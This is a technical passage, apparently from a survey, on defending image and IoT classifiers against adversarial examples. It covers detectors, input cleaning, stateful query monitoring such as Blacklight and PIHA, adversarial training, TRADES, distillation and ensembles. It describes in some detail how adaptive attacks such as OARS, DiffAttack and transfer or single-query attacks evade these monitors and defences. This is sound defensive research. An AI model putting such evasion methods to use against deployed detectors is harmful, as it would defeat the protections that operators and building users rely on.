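Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered inputs correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector is reliable up to a budget of ε. That means it accepts the original input x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every input within a distance ε of x. Then anyone can use it to build a classifier that is reliable up to ε/2:

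1. Give the detector the input x′, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts it, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x′ until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

The search must succeed because x itself is within ε/2 of x′. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the detector gives only correct labels. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

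The search would take far too long for anyone to run this classifier in practice. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because researchers don't know how to gain robustness by spending more computing time on each input, and the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness. Researchers should therefore be as sceptical of a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier, even a slow one, as they would be of a claim to have built that classifier.

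He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed in 2021. One detector for CIFAR-10 claimed 75% robust accuracy against perturbations of L2 size up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a size of 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. The claims for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied a classifier with 67% robust accuracy, compared with 54% for the best one. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and most had tested only fixed attacks.

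The detector supposedly resisted changes to MNIST digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another category. This claim failed an even simpler check, because an attacker who can make changes that large can turn a 3 into a genuine 8, and no detector can flag it without also flagging real 8s.

The same question applies to the charging-station results. If the features ran from 0 to 1, as the budgets suggest, a budget of 0.91 lets an attacker turn almost any session into almost any other, including a normal one. A detector that still scores above 0.9 at such budgets must be recognising traces of these particular attacks.

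Tramèr's argument doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, and a breakthrough remains possible. It also doesn't cover stickers or patterned glasses, because the usual measure of a patch's size isn't a proper distance, which the last step of the proof requires. For methods with provable robustness, the results fit the theory well. On CIFAR-10, the best provable classifier in his comparison had 39% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and a provable detector had 37% at twice that budget, 8/255.

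### Cleaning before classification

Cleaning processes every input the same way, without first deciding whether it is adversarial. For images, the simple methods are JPEG compression, blurring and denoising networks. These can stop an attacker who hasn't planned for them, and compression stopped most of the adversarial images that Panebianco and colleagues produced. Tramèr lists denoising and compression among the simple approaches already known to be ineffective against stronger attacks. An attacker can account for the cleaning step when calculating the perturbation, and if that step has no useful gradients, the technique that works against rounding usually works here too.

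Cleaning can also damage data that the model needs. Meskini and colleagues reduced the precision of the records given to their anomaly detectors to see whether this would weaken the attacks. Without cleaning, CatBoost's average F1 under PGD was 0.76 on the charging data and 0.91 on the clean-room data. Rounding to 16 levels lowered these scores to 0.28 and 0.60. Many other combinations scored about 0.27, the same as a model that labels every record an anomaly would score if 16% of the records were anomalies. The models had been trained on precise values, so training them on rounded values might avoid some of the loss.

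Defenders can use diffusion models to clean altered images. In DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues presented in 2022, the defender first adds enough random noise to hide the perturbation but not the image's content. A diffusion model then removes the noise, which should leave a clean version of the original. The defender doesn't have to know the attack or retrain the classifier, and the first results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were better than those of adversarial training.

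Early evaluations overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based cleaning. Computing gradients through the many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early attacks approximated them. In 2023 Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li published *DiffAttack*, which handles these gradients better and lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20%. In *DiffBreak*, Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu found errors in the gradients that earlier attacks had used. They also pointed out that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until the random noise lets the attack succeed. They report that the defence collapses when both problems are taken into account. A majority vote over several cleaned copies restored some robustness, but a different type of perturbation defeated that too. Diffusion-based cleaning may still make attacks harder, but its early robustness figures are not a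 good reason to rely on it. It is also slow, because the diffusion model has to run many times for each image.

Cleaning has a more basic problem in anomaly detection, because a cleaner trained on normal data makes its input look more normal. If the input comes from an overheating pump or a malicious network flow, the cleaner may remove the signs that the detector relies on, which is what the attacker wanted. Cleaning suits classifiers whose categories are all ordinary things, such as the faces of enrolled people.

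### A million readings a day

IoT papers regularly report near-perfect detection. Danesh and colleagues report 100%, Alasmary and colleagues 97.79%, and Meskini and colleagues cite a detector for industrial systems by Babadi and colleagues that reached 98% to 99% on two types of attack. But detectors that had caught 98% and 98.5% of the examples from an attacker unaware of them failed every time against Carlini and Wagner. A detector can therefore catch nearly all fixed attacks and still give no protection against an adaptive one, and none of the IoT results rules this out.

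Even if such a rate held up, most of the alarms could still be false. Suppose a network of buildings sends a million readings a day and an attacker has altered ten of them. A detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% will catch all ten on most days. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 readings, or about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is

d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p)),

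where d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of readings that are altered. Here it is about 0.1%, or one alarm in a thousand. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%.

F1 scores from balanced tests do not show this. The same detector has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.99 when half of the test records are altered, but its F1 is only 0.002 when ten readings in a million are altered. At the inner-layer detector's 28% false-positive rate, the operator would get 280,000 false alarms a day.

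An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row from the same sensor. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million readings, while an attacker who altered three successive readings would still set off all three alarms 97% of the time. But a faulty thermometer or an open window can produce strange readings for hours, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and waiting for three would remove far fewer of them.

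## Detecting attacks from the pattern of queries

A cloud operator can look for attacks by comparing each input with earlier ones. An attacker who searches for an adversarial example through the query interface sends many slightly different versions of one picture. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured this similarity in three attacks on ImageNet photographs and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together in L2 distance than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

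In stateful detection, the operator looks for this similarity by storing a compact description of each query and comparing every new query with the stored ones. If the match is too close, the operator refuses to answer or closes the account. The query that triggers this response doesn't have to be adversarial itself, because the aim is to stop the attacker's search before it succeeds.

### Comparing the queries from one account

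Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network E, the encoder, reduces each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 256. They trained it to give similar results for a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, so that simple edits would not hide a repetition. For a new query x, the detector finds the 50 stored queries x₁ to x₅₀ with the closest encodings and calculates

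d(x) = (1/50) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.

If d(x) is below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived as queries in random order.

This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The boundary attack, a label-only search that follows the edge of a category, needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries. That is the highest rate the design allows, because it clears the history after each alarm and then needs 50 queries for the next comparison. The attack always succeeded, but the attacker would have needed almost 300 accounts. When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries by altering each image at random, their most effective version succeeded 76% of the time and still set off 97 alarms.

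Storing the query encodings costs the operator very little. In 2019 Google's image service accepted up to 1,800 queries a minute from each user. A user who sent queries at that rate for 100 hours would have produced 10.8 million encodings, which would have taken up 5.5 GB and cost about $0.14 a month to store.

Needing multiple accounts is a weak barrier to attackers. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran newer attacks against the same detector. Two of these, which accept any wrong label, needed only two or three accounts on average. The targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, needed 18 to 21, still few for someone who can register accounts automatically.

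### Fingerprints shared across all accounts

Blacklight, the system that Li and colleagues designed, keeps one store for the whole service, so opening more accounts doesn't help. It processes each image as follows:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It lays the values out in a single row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for larger photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
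3. It combines each run with a secret random value and converts it to a hash, a string of bits from which an attacker can't feasibly work out the pixels.
4. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order. These are the image's fingerprint.
5. It rejects the query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any one earlier query.

Two nearly identical images share most of their runs and therefore most of their fingerprint. The attacker can't tell which runs the fingerprint covers, because that depends on the secret value.

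Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks and four image collections. It usually detected an attack within 2 to 7 queries and flagged over 95% of the attack's queries, but the boundary attack took 19 to 48 queries to detect. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. By comparison, the per-account detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries, so attackers who ignored its alarms succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

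Blacklight's false-positive rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. A million fingerprints fit into about 2 GB, and searching 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds.

The operator has to clear the store periodically, for example once a day. Li and colleagues calculated that an attack needing more than a thousand queries would take about three years if the attacker stopped at every rejection and waited for the next reset. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues needed only 16 to 20 queries on commercial services, so even at one query a day it would take less than three weeks.

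*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when an image changes in ways people hardly notice. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA blurs fine detail, converts the image to a different colour space, and records patterns of lighter and darker neighbouring pixels in each small block. It stores one hash per image for all accounts together and rejects a query whose hash is too close to an earlier one. The method works only for images. When Feng and colleagues tested both defences, PIHA let more attacks through than Blacklight, with success rates of up to 39% for attackers who made no effort to hide.

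### Attackers who vary their queries

Feng and colleagues then tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Their method, OARS, uses the service's refusals to estimate how different two queries must be to avoid detection, and adjusts the search accordingly. They added it to six existing attacks, and the table gives the range of success rates.

| Detector and images (Feng and colleagues) | Original attacks | With OARS |
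|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight, faces | 0% | 73–100% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| PIHA, faces | 0–39% | 70–100% |

The extra queries cost the attacker very little. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a defence and 1,540 against Blacklight. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra roughly 640 cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost in the study was about $18.

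OARS also worked against a malware detector for industrial IoT systems. The detector keeps a history of each account's queries and treats each program file as an image. OARS raised one attack's success rate from 0% to 100%, while another attack had already reached 91% without it. But the attacks changed bytes as if they were pixels, so the altered programs may no longer have run.

An operator can't easily fix this by making the detector more sensitive. When Feng and colleagues loosened Blacklight's definition of "similar" to catch more attacks, it wrongly flagged 0.9% of normal queries, up from 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they ran Blacklight and PIHA together, attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time.

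An attacker learns something about the detection rule from each refusal. The service could return a random label instead of refusing, but then a customer who sent the same photograph twice might get a wrong answer the second time, which is the kind of mistake the attacker wants the service to make.

An attacker may be able to vary the queries without much probing. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of the queries from their label-only attack. The attack's short length can't fully explain this, because Blacklight detected most earlier attacks within seven queries.

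Newer detectors examine more than pairs of images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that two normal queries can be similar by coincidence, so its detector, QPA, links related queries into a graph and judges the whole group. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes analysing how queries change from one to the next, as the detector GWAD does. A third system, AdvQDet, responds to a suspicious query by repeating the answer it gave to the most similar earlier image rather than refusing, so the attacker learns less. OARS never succeeded against any of the three detectors, according to the papers that describe them.

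In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues found weaknesses in all three detectors. QPA and GWAD had been tested mainly under L2 budgets and proved vulnerable under L∞ budgets. AdvQDet was more robust, but a new attack with 22 restarts defeated it for 39% of images at a budget of 0.05 and 75.5% at 0.09. Randomly cropping and resizing each input before classification lowered attack success rates by up to 26.5%, so a detector may work better combined with another defence. Ali and colleagues also point out that nobody had reported AdvQDet's false-positive rate. A false positive would give a customer whose picture resembled someone else's the answer for that other person's picture.

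### Why surveillance video is the hard normal case

A fixed camera produces nearly identical pictures even when there is no attack. If the office building's entry camera sent a still to the cloud every few seconds, it would send thousands of pictures of the same empty doorway overnight. A detector that checks only for similarity between queries would mistake these pictures for an attack.

Lee and colleagues designed a system that looks for another sign of an attack, a drift in the model's confidence over time. Confidence tends to drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. The researchers expected the confidence for ordinary camera stills to vary without any pattern.

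Like Blacklight, their system starts by looking for similar queries, but it uses more randomness. It shifts the pixel values by a secret amount, rounds them coarsely, and randomly rounds some of them up. It then compares randomly chosen runs of pixels with those from earlier queries. The secret randomness makes it harder for an attacker to find changes that alter the fingerprint but barely alter the picture, as Lee and colleagues had done for Blacklight.

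Once the system has collected at least 15 similar queries, it takes the label that the model gave to the earliest one and lists the model's confidence in that label for every query in the group. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over k = 1 to m.

Here n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between confidence scores k places apart, and m is the largest gap considered. The system raises an alarm if the probability that independent scores would give a Q at least this large is below 2.5%. Suppose n is 15 and the test considers only neighbouring scores (m = 1). If their correlation is 0.8, Q is 11.7 and the probability is below 0.1%, so the system raises an alarm. If the correlation is 0.2, Q is 0.7 and the probability is about 39%, so it raises no alarm. The operator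 can run this test even if customers see only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

Lee and colleagues hid queries from five attacks in a stream of ordinary photographs and camera stills. On ImageNet, their system detected 98% to 100% of the attack queries, with an average false-positive rate of 0.06. Blacklight at its default settings detected 91%, with a false-positive rate of 0.42, mostly because of the camera stills. Tuning Blacklight's settings on the same kind of data reduced its false-positive rate to zero, but also reduced its detection rate to 54%. On CIFAR-10, their system detected every attack query with no false positives.

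The false-positive rate of 0.06 is an average over the five attacks, and the highest figure was 0.09. Lee and colleagues define this rate both as the share of normal queries that the system flags and as the share of flagged queries that are normal. Under the first definition, which is the usual one, 0.06 would mean 60,000 false alarms in a million normal queries. Under the second, 6% of alarms would be false in this test, but the share would be higher on a service where attacks are rarer.

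The stills in that stream were also in random order, which removes any natural drift in the scores. A separate test used successive stills. For ImageNet, the table shows how many of 100 sequences of each kind the systems flagged.

| System (Lee and colleagues) | Attacks | Random photographs | One photograph with varying noise | Successive camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
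| Blacklight, tuned | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New system | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the score test helps, at least for these cameras. But a person walking towards a lens, or a slow sunrise, could make the model's confidence drift just as an attack does. The method would suit the building's heating model even less. Indoor temperatures change slowly, so successive inputs are similar and successive forecasts depend on one another even without an attack.

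It is also unclear how well the system would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the comparison of queries, not the score test. OARS never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but in the same experiment it also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. Lee and colleagues probably used a weaker version of OARS, so its failure against their own system is weaker evidence that the system can resist such an attacker.

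A bigger problem may be that the system detects some attacks too late. It needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, while the attack by Liu and colleagues was typically over after 20. The system does need little processing time and storage. Without a graphics processor, it checked an ImageNet query in about 5 milliseconds, and its stored data never exceeded about 25 MB.

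### Limiting queries and answers

A rate limit works only if it is far below what ordinary customers might want. With a limit of 1,800 queries a minute, the boundary attack's 14,720 queries take about eight minutes. With a limit of 100 a day, they would take almost five months from one account, but a 20-query attack would still fit within one day's limit. The attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts.

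Rounding the confidence scores hides small changes from the attacker. If the score falls from 0.9132 to 0.9129, a service that reports two decimal places returns 0.91 both times. Liu and colleagues note that some services already withhold scores entirely, to protect privacy and because mobile devices have limited resources. Withholding scores prevents attacks that need them, but not attacks that use only the predicted label.

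Withholding scores can also make an attack easier to detect. One label-only attack that Chen and colleagues tested estimates each missing score by sending 50 slightly different images and counting the labels, which produces the kind of repetition that a stateful detector flags. But withholding scores also takes them away from customers who need them, such as those running an entry system that rejects uncertain matches.

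Operators can also look for attempts to copy the model. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues presented in 2019, measures the L2 distances between a customer's queries and raises an alarm if their distribution doesn't follow a bell curve. This can work against the extraction method of Papernot and colleagues, which makes each new digit by changing every pixel value of an earlier one by 0.1. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the new image is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, before any values are clipped to the valid range. Many queries at nearly the same distance produce a spike in the distribution that ordinary customers' images would not.

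Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade PRADA by transforming the images or by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a more direct approach, which applies the usual comparison with stored queries to extraction. It does so because extraction methods like this one build each query from an earlier one. This comparison would not help against a surrogate trained on unrelated images.

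### Attacks that need only one query

An attacker who prepares a perturbation on a surrogate model can send the finished image as the first and only query. Stateful detection can't flag it, however good the comparison is, because the store contains no similar queries. Yuan et al. and Wang et al. attacked commercial image-and-text models this way.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest combining their detector with a model trained to resist transferred perturbations. In their test, such training cut the success rate of transferred FGSM examples from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

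Attackers can also avoid query monitoring when a connected device runs its model locally. An intruder can buy the same camera that a building uses at its entrance and test thousands of pictures on it at home, where the building's operator can't see them.

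## Training models to resist, and proving that they do

An attacker who sends a single, already altered image can get past a query monitor, and one who knows about an input filter can usually get past that too. The model then has to classify the altered input correctly. Engineers can train the model so that small alterations are less likely to change its answer, and for some models they can prove that no alteration up to a stated size will change it.

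### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed every input as harmfully as the budget allows:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is the engineer's. For their CIFAR-10 network, one training step went as follows:

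1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255, then take seven PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, and compute the slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the correct labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss, then move on to the next batch.

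The engineer computes new perturbations every time an image comes up again, because the network has changed since the last ones.

Suppose the two measurements in the earlier example have weights of 1 and 40, and an input from the positive category measures 1 and 0.1, for a score of 5. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and −0.1, and the score falls to −3.2. An ordinary training step on the original input would raise both weights. A step on the altered input (with a logistic loss and a step size of 1) raises the first weight from 1 to 1.77 and lowers the second from 40 to 39.9. Over many steps, training pushes the second weight towards zero, and the model stops using the second measurement, which is reliable but fragile.

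Adversarial training also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. Under attack, the network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when PGD took seven steps, as in training, and 45.8% when PGD took 20. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the robust accuracy was 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

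The same network did much better against an attacker without access to it. Perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network of the same design lowered its accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, which is good news for cloud operators worried about transfer attacks. But an attacker can also train a robust surrogate, and perturbations computed on a second adversarially trained copy lowered the accuracy to 64.2%.

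Adversarial training can also fail if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every input the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

### Why training on one-step attacks can fail

Training with FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation per image to create the attack. But FGSM always moves every pixel by the full budget, so training uses the loss at only one point near each image. Training can lower the loss at that point and leave it high elsewhere. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 0.1 at the point FGSM reaches, and 3 halfway between them. The network looks robust to FGSM, but PGD, which takes smaller steps, finds the peak.

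When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to those examples, did badly on ordinary images and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss was often nearly linear, so FGSM and PGD found similar perturbations and training on FGSM examples was reasonable.

In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found a partial remedy in starting FGSM from a random point. Their CIFAR-10 network reached about 45% robust accuracy against PGD after six minutes of training. They also described how one-step training can suddenly collapse, so that accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero while accuracy against FGSM stays high. An engineer can detect this by running PGD on a few images during training, and stop when the accuracy drops.

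This problem also applies to results on network traffic. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* reports 94.5% accuracy against FGSM, which is weak evidence of how well the model would withstand PGD. Raj and colleagues ran both attacks on an undefended neural network, and PGD lowered its accuracy more. With a perturbation budget of 0.01 standard deviations, accuracy was 95.5% under FGSM and 85.4% under PGD. With a budget of 0.1, it was 49.5% under FGSM and 28.7% under PGD.

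### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Ordinary adversarial training gives the engineer no direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups. One group consists of inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The other consists of inputs that it gets right but that lie so close to a category boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

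L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term rewards the correct label on the original input. In the second, D measures how much the model's output changes under the worst perturbation, and β sets the weight given to that change. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes D as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which feature-squeezing detectors can also use. Suppose there are only two categories, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 90% for the original input and 60% for the altered one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β at 1, the two terms are of similar size, but with β at 6, the second grows to 1.36 and dominates training.

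Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and a budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255:

| β (Zhang and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. A larger network reached 56.6% robust and 84.9% clean accuracy with β at 6. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy barely changed.

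The most robust of these three models makes fewer mistakes than the least robust one only if an attacker has altered more than about 28% of the inputs, so it would rarely be worth using if all mistakes were equally serious. At an entrance, however, admitting an intruder may be a disaster, while turning away an enrolled person is a nuisance. Even so, an intruder who can try several patterns would still get past a model that resists half of them.

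Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The categories alternate along a line in stripes of width ε, which is also the furthest an attacker can move an input. A perfect classifier makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can make it wrong on every input by pushing the input into the next stripe. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example is rather artificial, because the attack changes the input's true category and the perfect classifier is counted as wrong for giving the new one. It therefore doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs.

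The second term of TRADES doesn't use the label, so unlabelled data can help train the model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses an ordinary model to label the extra inputs, then trains the robust model to match those labels and keep its answers stable. This could suit a building, where sensors produce thousands of unlabelled readings a day, but the robust model would also learn the ordinary model's mistakes.

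Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per image needs eight gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one, and Zhang and colleagues write that it is typically more than ten times slower. In 2019, Ali Shafahi and colleagues reduced the extra time by using each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the model's parameters. The extra time hardly matters for intrusion detectors, because networks of the size used in one 2026 study take less than 40 seconds to train on their own, and even ten times that is only minutes.

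### How robust the best image models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, ranks defences under one standard test, AutoAttack. This test combines several versions of PGD and related gradient attacks with the Square Attack, which needs only confidence scores and so can expose defences that merely hide their gradients. AutoAttack is stricter than the PGD tests in the original papers. For example, it lowers the larger TRADES network's robust accuracy from 56.6% to 53.1%.

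By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 models classified about 74% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 8/255. One, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 73.7% on attacked images and 93.7% on clean ones. On ImageNet, leading entries scored around 60% at a smaller budget of 4/255. A separate project, AdvXL, reported about 71% after adversarial training on roughly a billion web images. Later models may have done better.

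Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how robustness grows with the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the artificial images added to it. They projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise slowly and level off near 90%, and concluded that closing the gap with more computing power alone was impractical. In a small test, people did no better than about 90% on the altered images, because some perturbations had changed what the picture showed. Part of the remaining gap is therefore due to the test, but the larger part, from 74% to 90%, is a real weakness of the models.

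These figures apply only to the type of perturbation tested. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in 2019 that training a model against perturbations bounded by one norm can leave it weak against those bounded by another. They also found that training against several norms at once usually makes a model less robust to each than training against that norm alone.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2015. They reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on a digit classifier from about 95% to less than 0.5%. The method uses a temperature T when it converts the network's raw scores Z into probabilities:

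P(i) = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(Zⱼ / T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The engineer trains one network at, say, T = 100 and records its probabilities for every training image. A digit might get 80% for "7", 15% for "1" and a little for the rest. The engineer then trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at T = 100, and sets T back to 1 before using the second network.

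That last change explains both the defence's apparent success and its failure. To give reasonable probabilities at T = 100, the second network learns to produce raw scores about a hundred times larger than usual. At T = 1, a top score that would normally lead the runner-up by 10 leads it by 1,000, and the runner-up's probability is exp(−1,000), which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, although the category boundary may be as close as before.

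Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016. Their attack uses the raw scores, which still change when the image does, and it succeeded on every distilled network they tested.

Vähäkainu and colleagues nevertheless recommended distillation for smart buildings in 2020. They said it worked against unknown threats, but warned that an attacker with enough computing power might find a way around it. Their description of distillation relied partly on an online glossary. They gave better advice elsewhere in the article, where they called adversarial training with PGD a state-of-the-art defence and noted that training with FGSM does not protect against PGD.

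The failure changed how researchers test defences, because a low success rate may only mean that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. If a one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD, or if perturbations computed on a surrogate succeed more often than those computed on the model itself, the gradients are probably misleading. A simple check is to remove the limit on perturbation size. An attack that can change every pixel by any amount should always succeed, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

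### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models by voting or averaging. Vähäkainu and colleagues recommended ensembles, citing a 2019 IoT study in which an ensemble improved robustness in some cases.

Voting helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose a perturbation from a surrogate fools each of three models 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools at least two of them, and therefore the vote, 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. Voting also helps less when the models are weak. If the perturbation fools each model 40% of the time, it fools the vote 35% of the time even with independent mistakes.

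Models trained on the same data usually share many of their weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of their robust CIFAR-10 network and computed a seven-step attack on it. This attack lowered the original network's accuracy about three fifths as much as the same attack computed on the original.

Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee independence either. Raj and colleagues computed perturbations on a neural network and also tested them on a random forest. At the smallest perturbation budget, the random forest did far worse than the network, so it would have weakened a vote between the two. They suggest combining their two neural networks instead, because one recognised normal traffic better under the strongest attack and the other recognised some kinds of scan better. But they attacked each network separately, so the results don't show how a vote would do against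 an attack on both.

An attacker who knows all the models can treat the ensemble as one large model and follow the average of their gradients. Warren He and colleagues attacked several combinations of weak defences this way in 2017, and small perturbations still defeated them. Researchers later trained the models in some ensembles to disagree, and one of these ensembles was among the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020.

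A related method, ensemble adversarial training, trains one model and uses other models only to supply perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a defense against transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect against an attacker with full access to the model, because PGD still reliably finds adversarial perturbations.

### Choosing a defence for each network flow

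*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), a system for IoT intrusion detection, is designed to make existing defences more effective by choosing among them for each record. Its ten options include PGD adversarial training, TRADES, training with random noise, feature squeezing and defensive distillation, which had been broken nine years earlier.

They trained all ten on each of four data sets and attacked the test records in nine ways. For attacks with a budget of 0.1, they worked out which defence did best on each record. They then trained a second model to predict the best defence from the record. To reduce the work, they used only the records that a simpler model rated most informative, in some cases just 1% of them. They tested the system with budgets of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3.

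The table shows the average F1 score, in per cent, over the nine attacks. "Perfect choice" is the score the system would get if it always picked the best defence, which would require knowing the right answer.

| Data set (Chen and colleagues) | No defence | Best single defence | SAGE | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 93.4 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.2 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 |
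| X-IIoTID | 18.0 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 95.9 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.6 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |

SAGE beat the best single defence on every data set, by between 2 and 9 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 201%, but that figure comes from WUSTL-IIoT alone. On that data set, the F1 score against one attack, DeepFool, rose by 1,800%, from 2.1 to 40.5. Averaging that percentage with the figures for the other eight attacks gives 201%, although the average score rose by only 1.9 points. TRADES, the best single defence on WUSTL-IIoT, did better than SAGE against five of the nine attacks.

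Among the single defences, PGD adversarial training worked best on UNSW-NB15, but training with random noise, which involves no attack, worked best on X-IIoTID and Edge-IIoTset. Results from image models are therefore a poor guide to which defence will work on a given network.

Chen and colleagues also withheld up to three attacks from training to see whether the gains would carry over. The average scores fell by only 1 to 6 points, which they take as evidence of stability, but the scores against the withheld attacks fell much further. On WUSTL-IIoT, the score against DeepFool fell from 36.2 to 1.0, close to the 1.4 scored without any defence. On Edge-IIoTset, the score against CaFA, an attack that tries to keep records consistent with the rules of the data, fell from 70.5 to 31.1. This is close to the 30.0 scored without any defence and well below the 55.2 scored by the best single defence.

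The average doesn't show this because six of the nine attacks are closely related to FGSM. BIM and PGD have identical scores in all the main results, so the average effectively counts one attack twice. A system trained on some of these attacks has seen attacks similar to the others. An intruder using a different method would succeed far more often than the average suggests.
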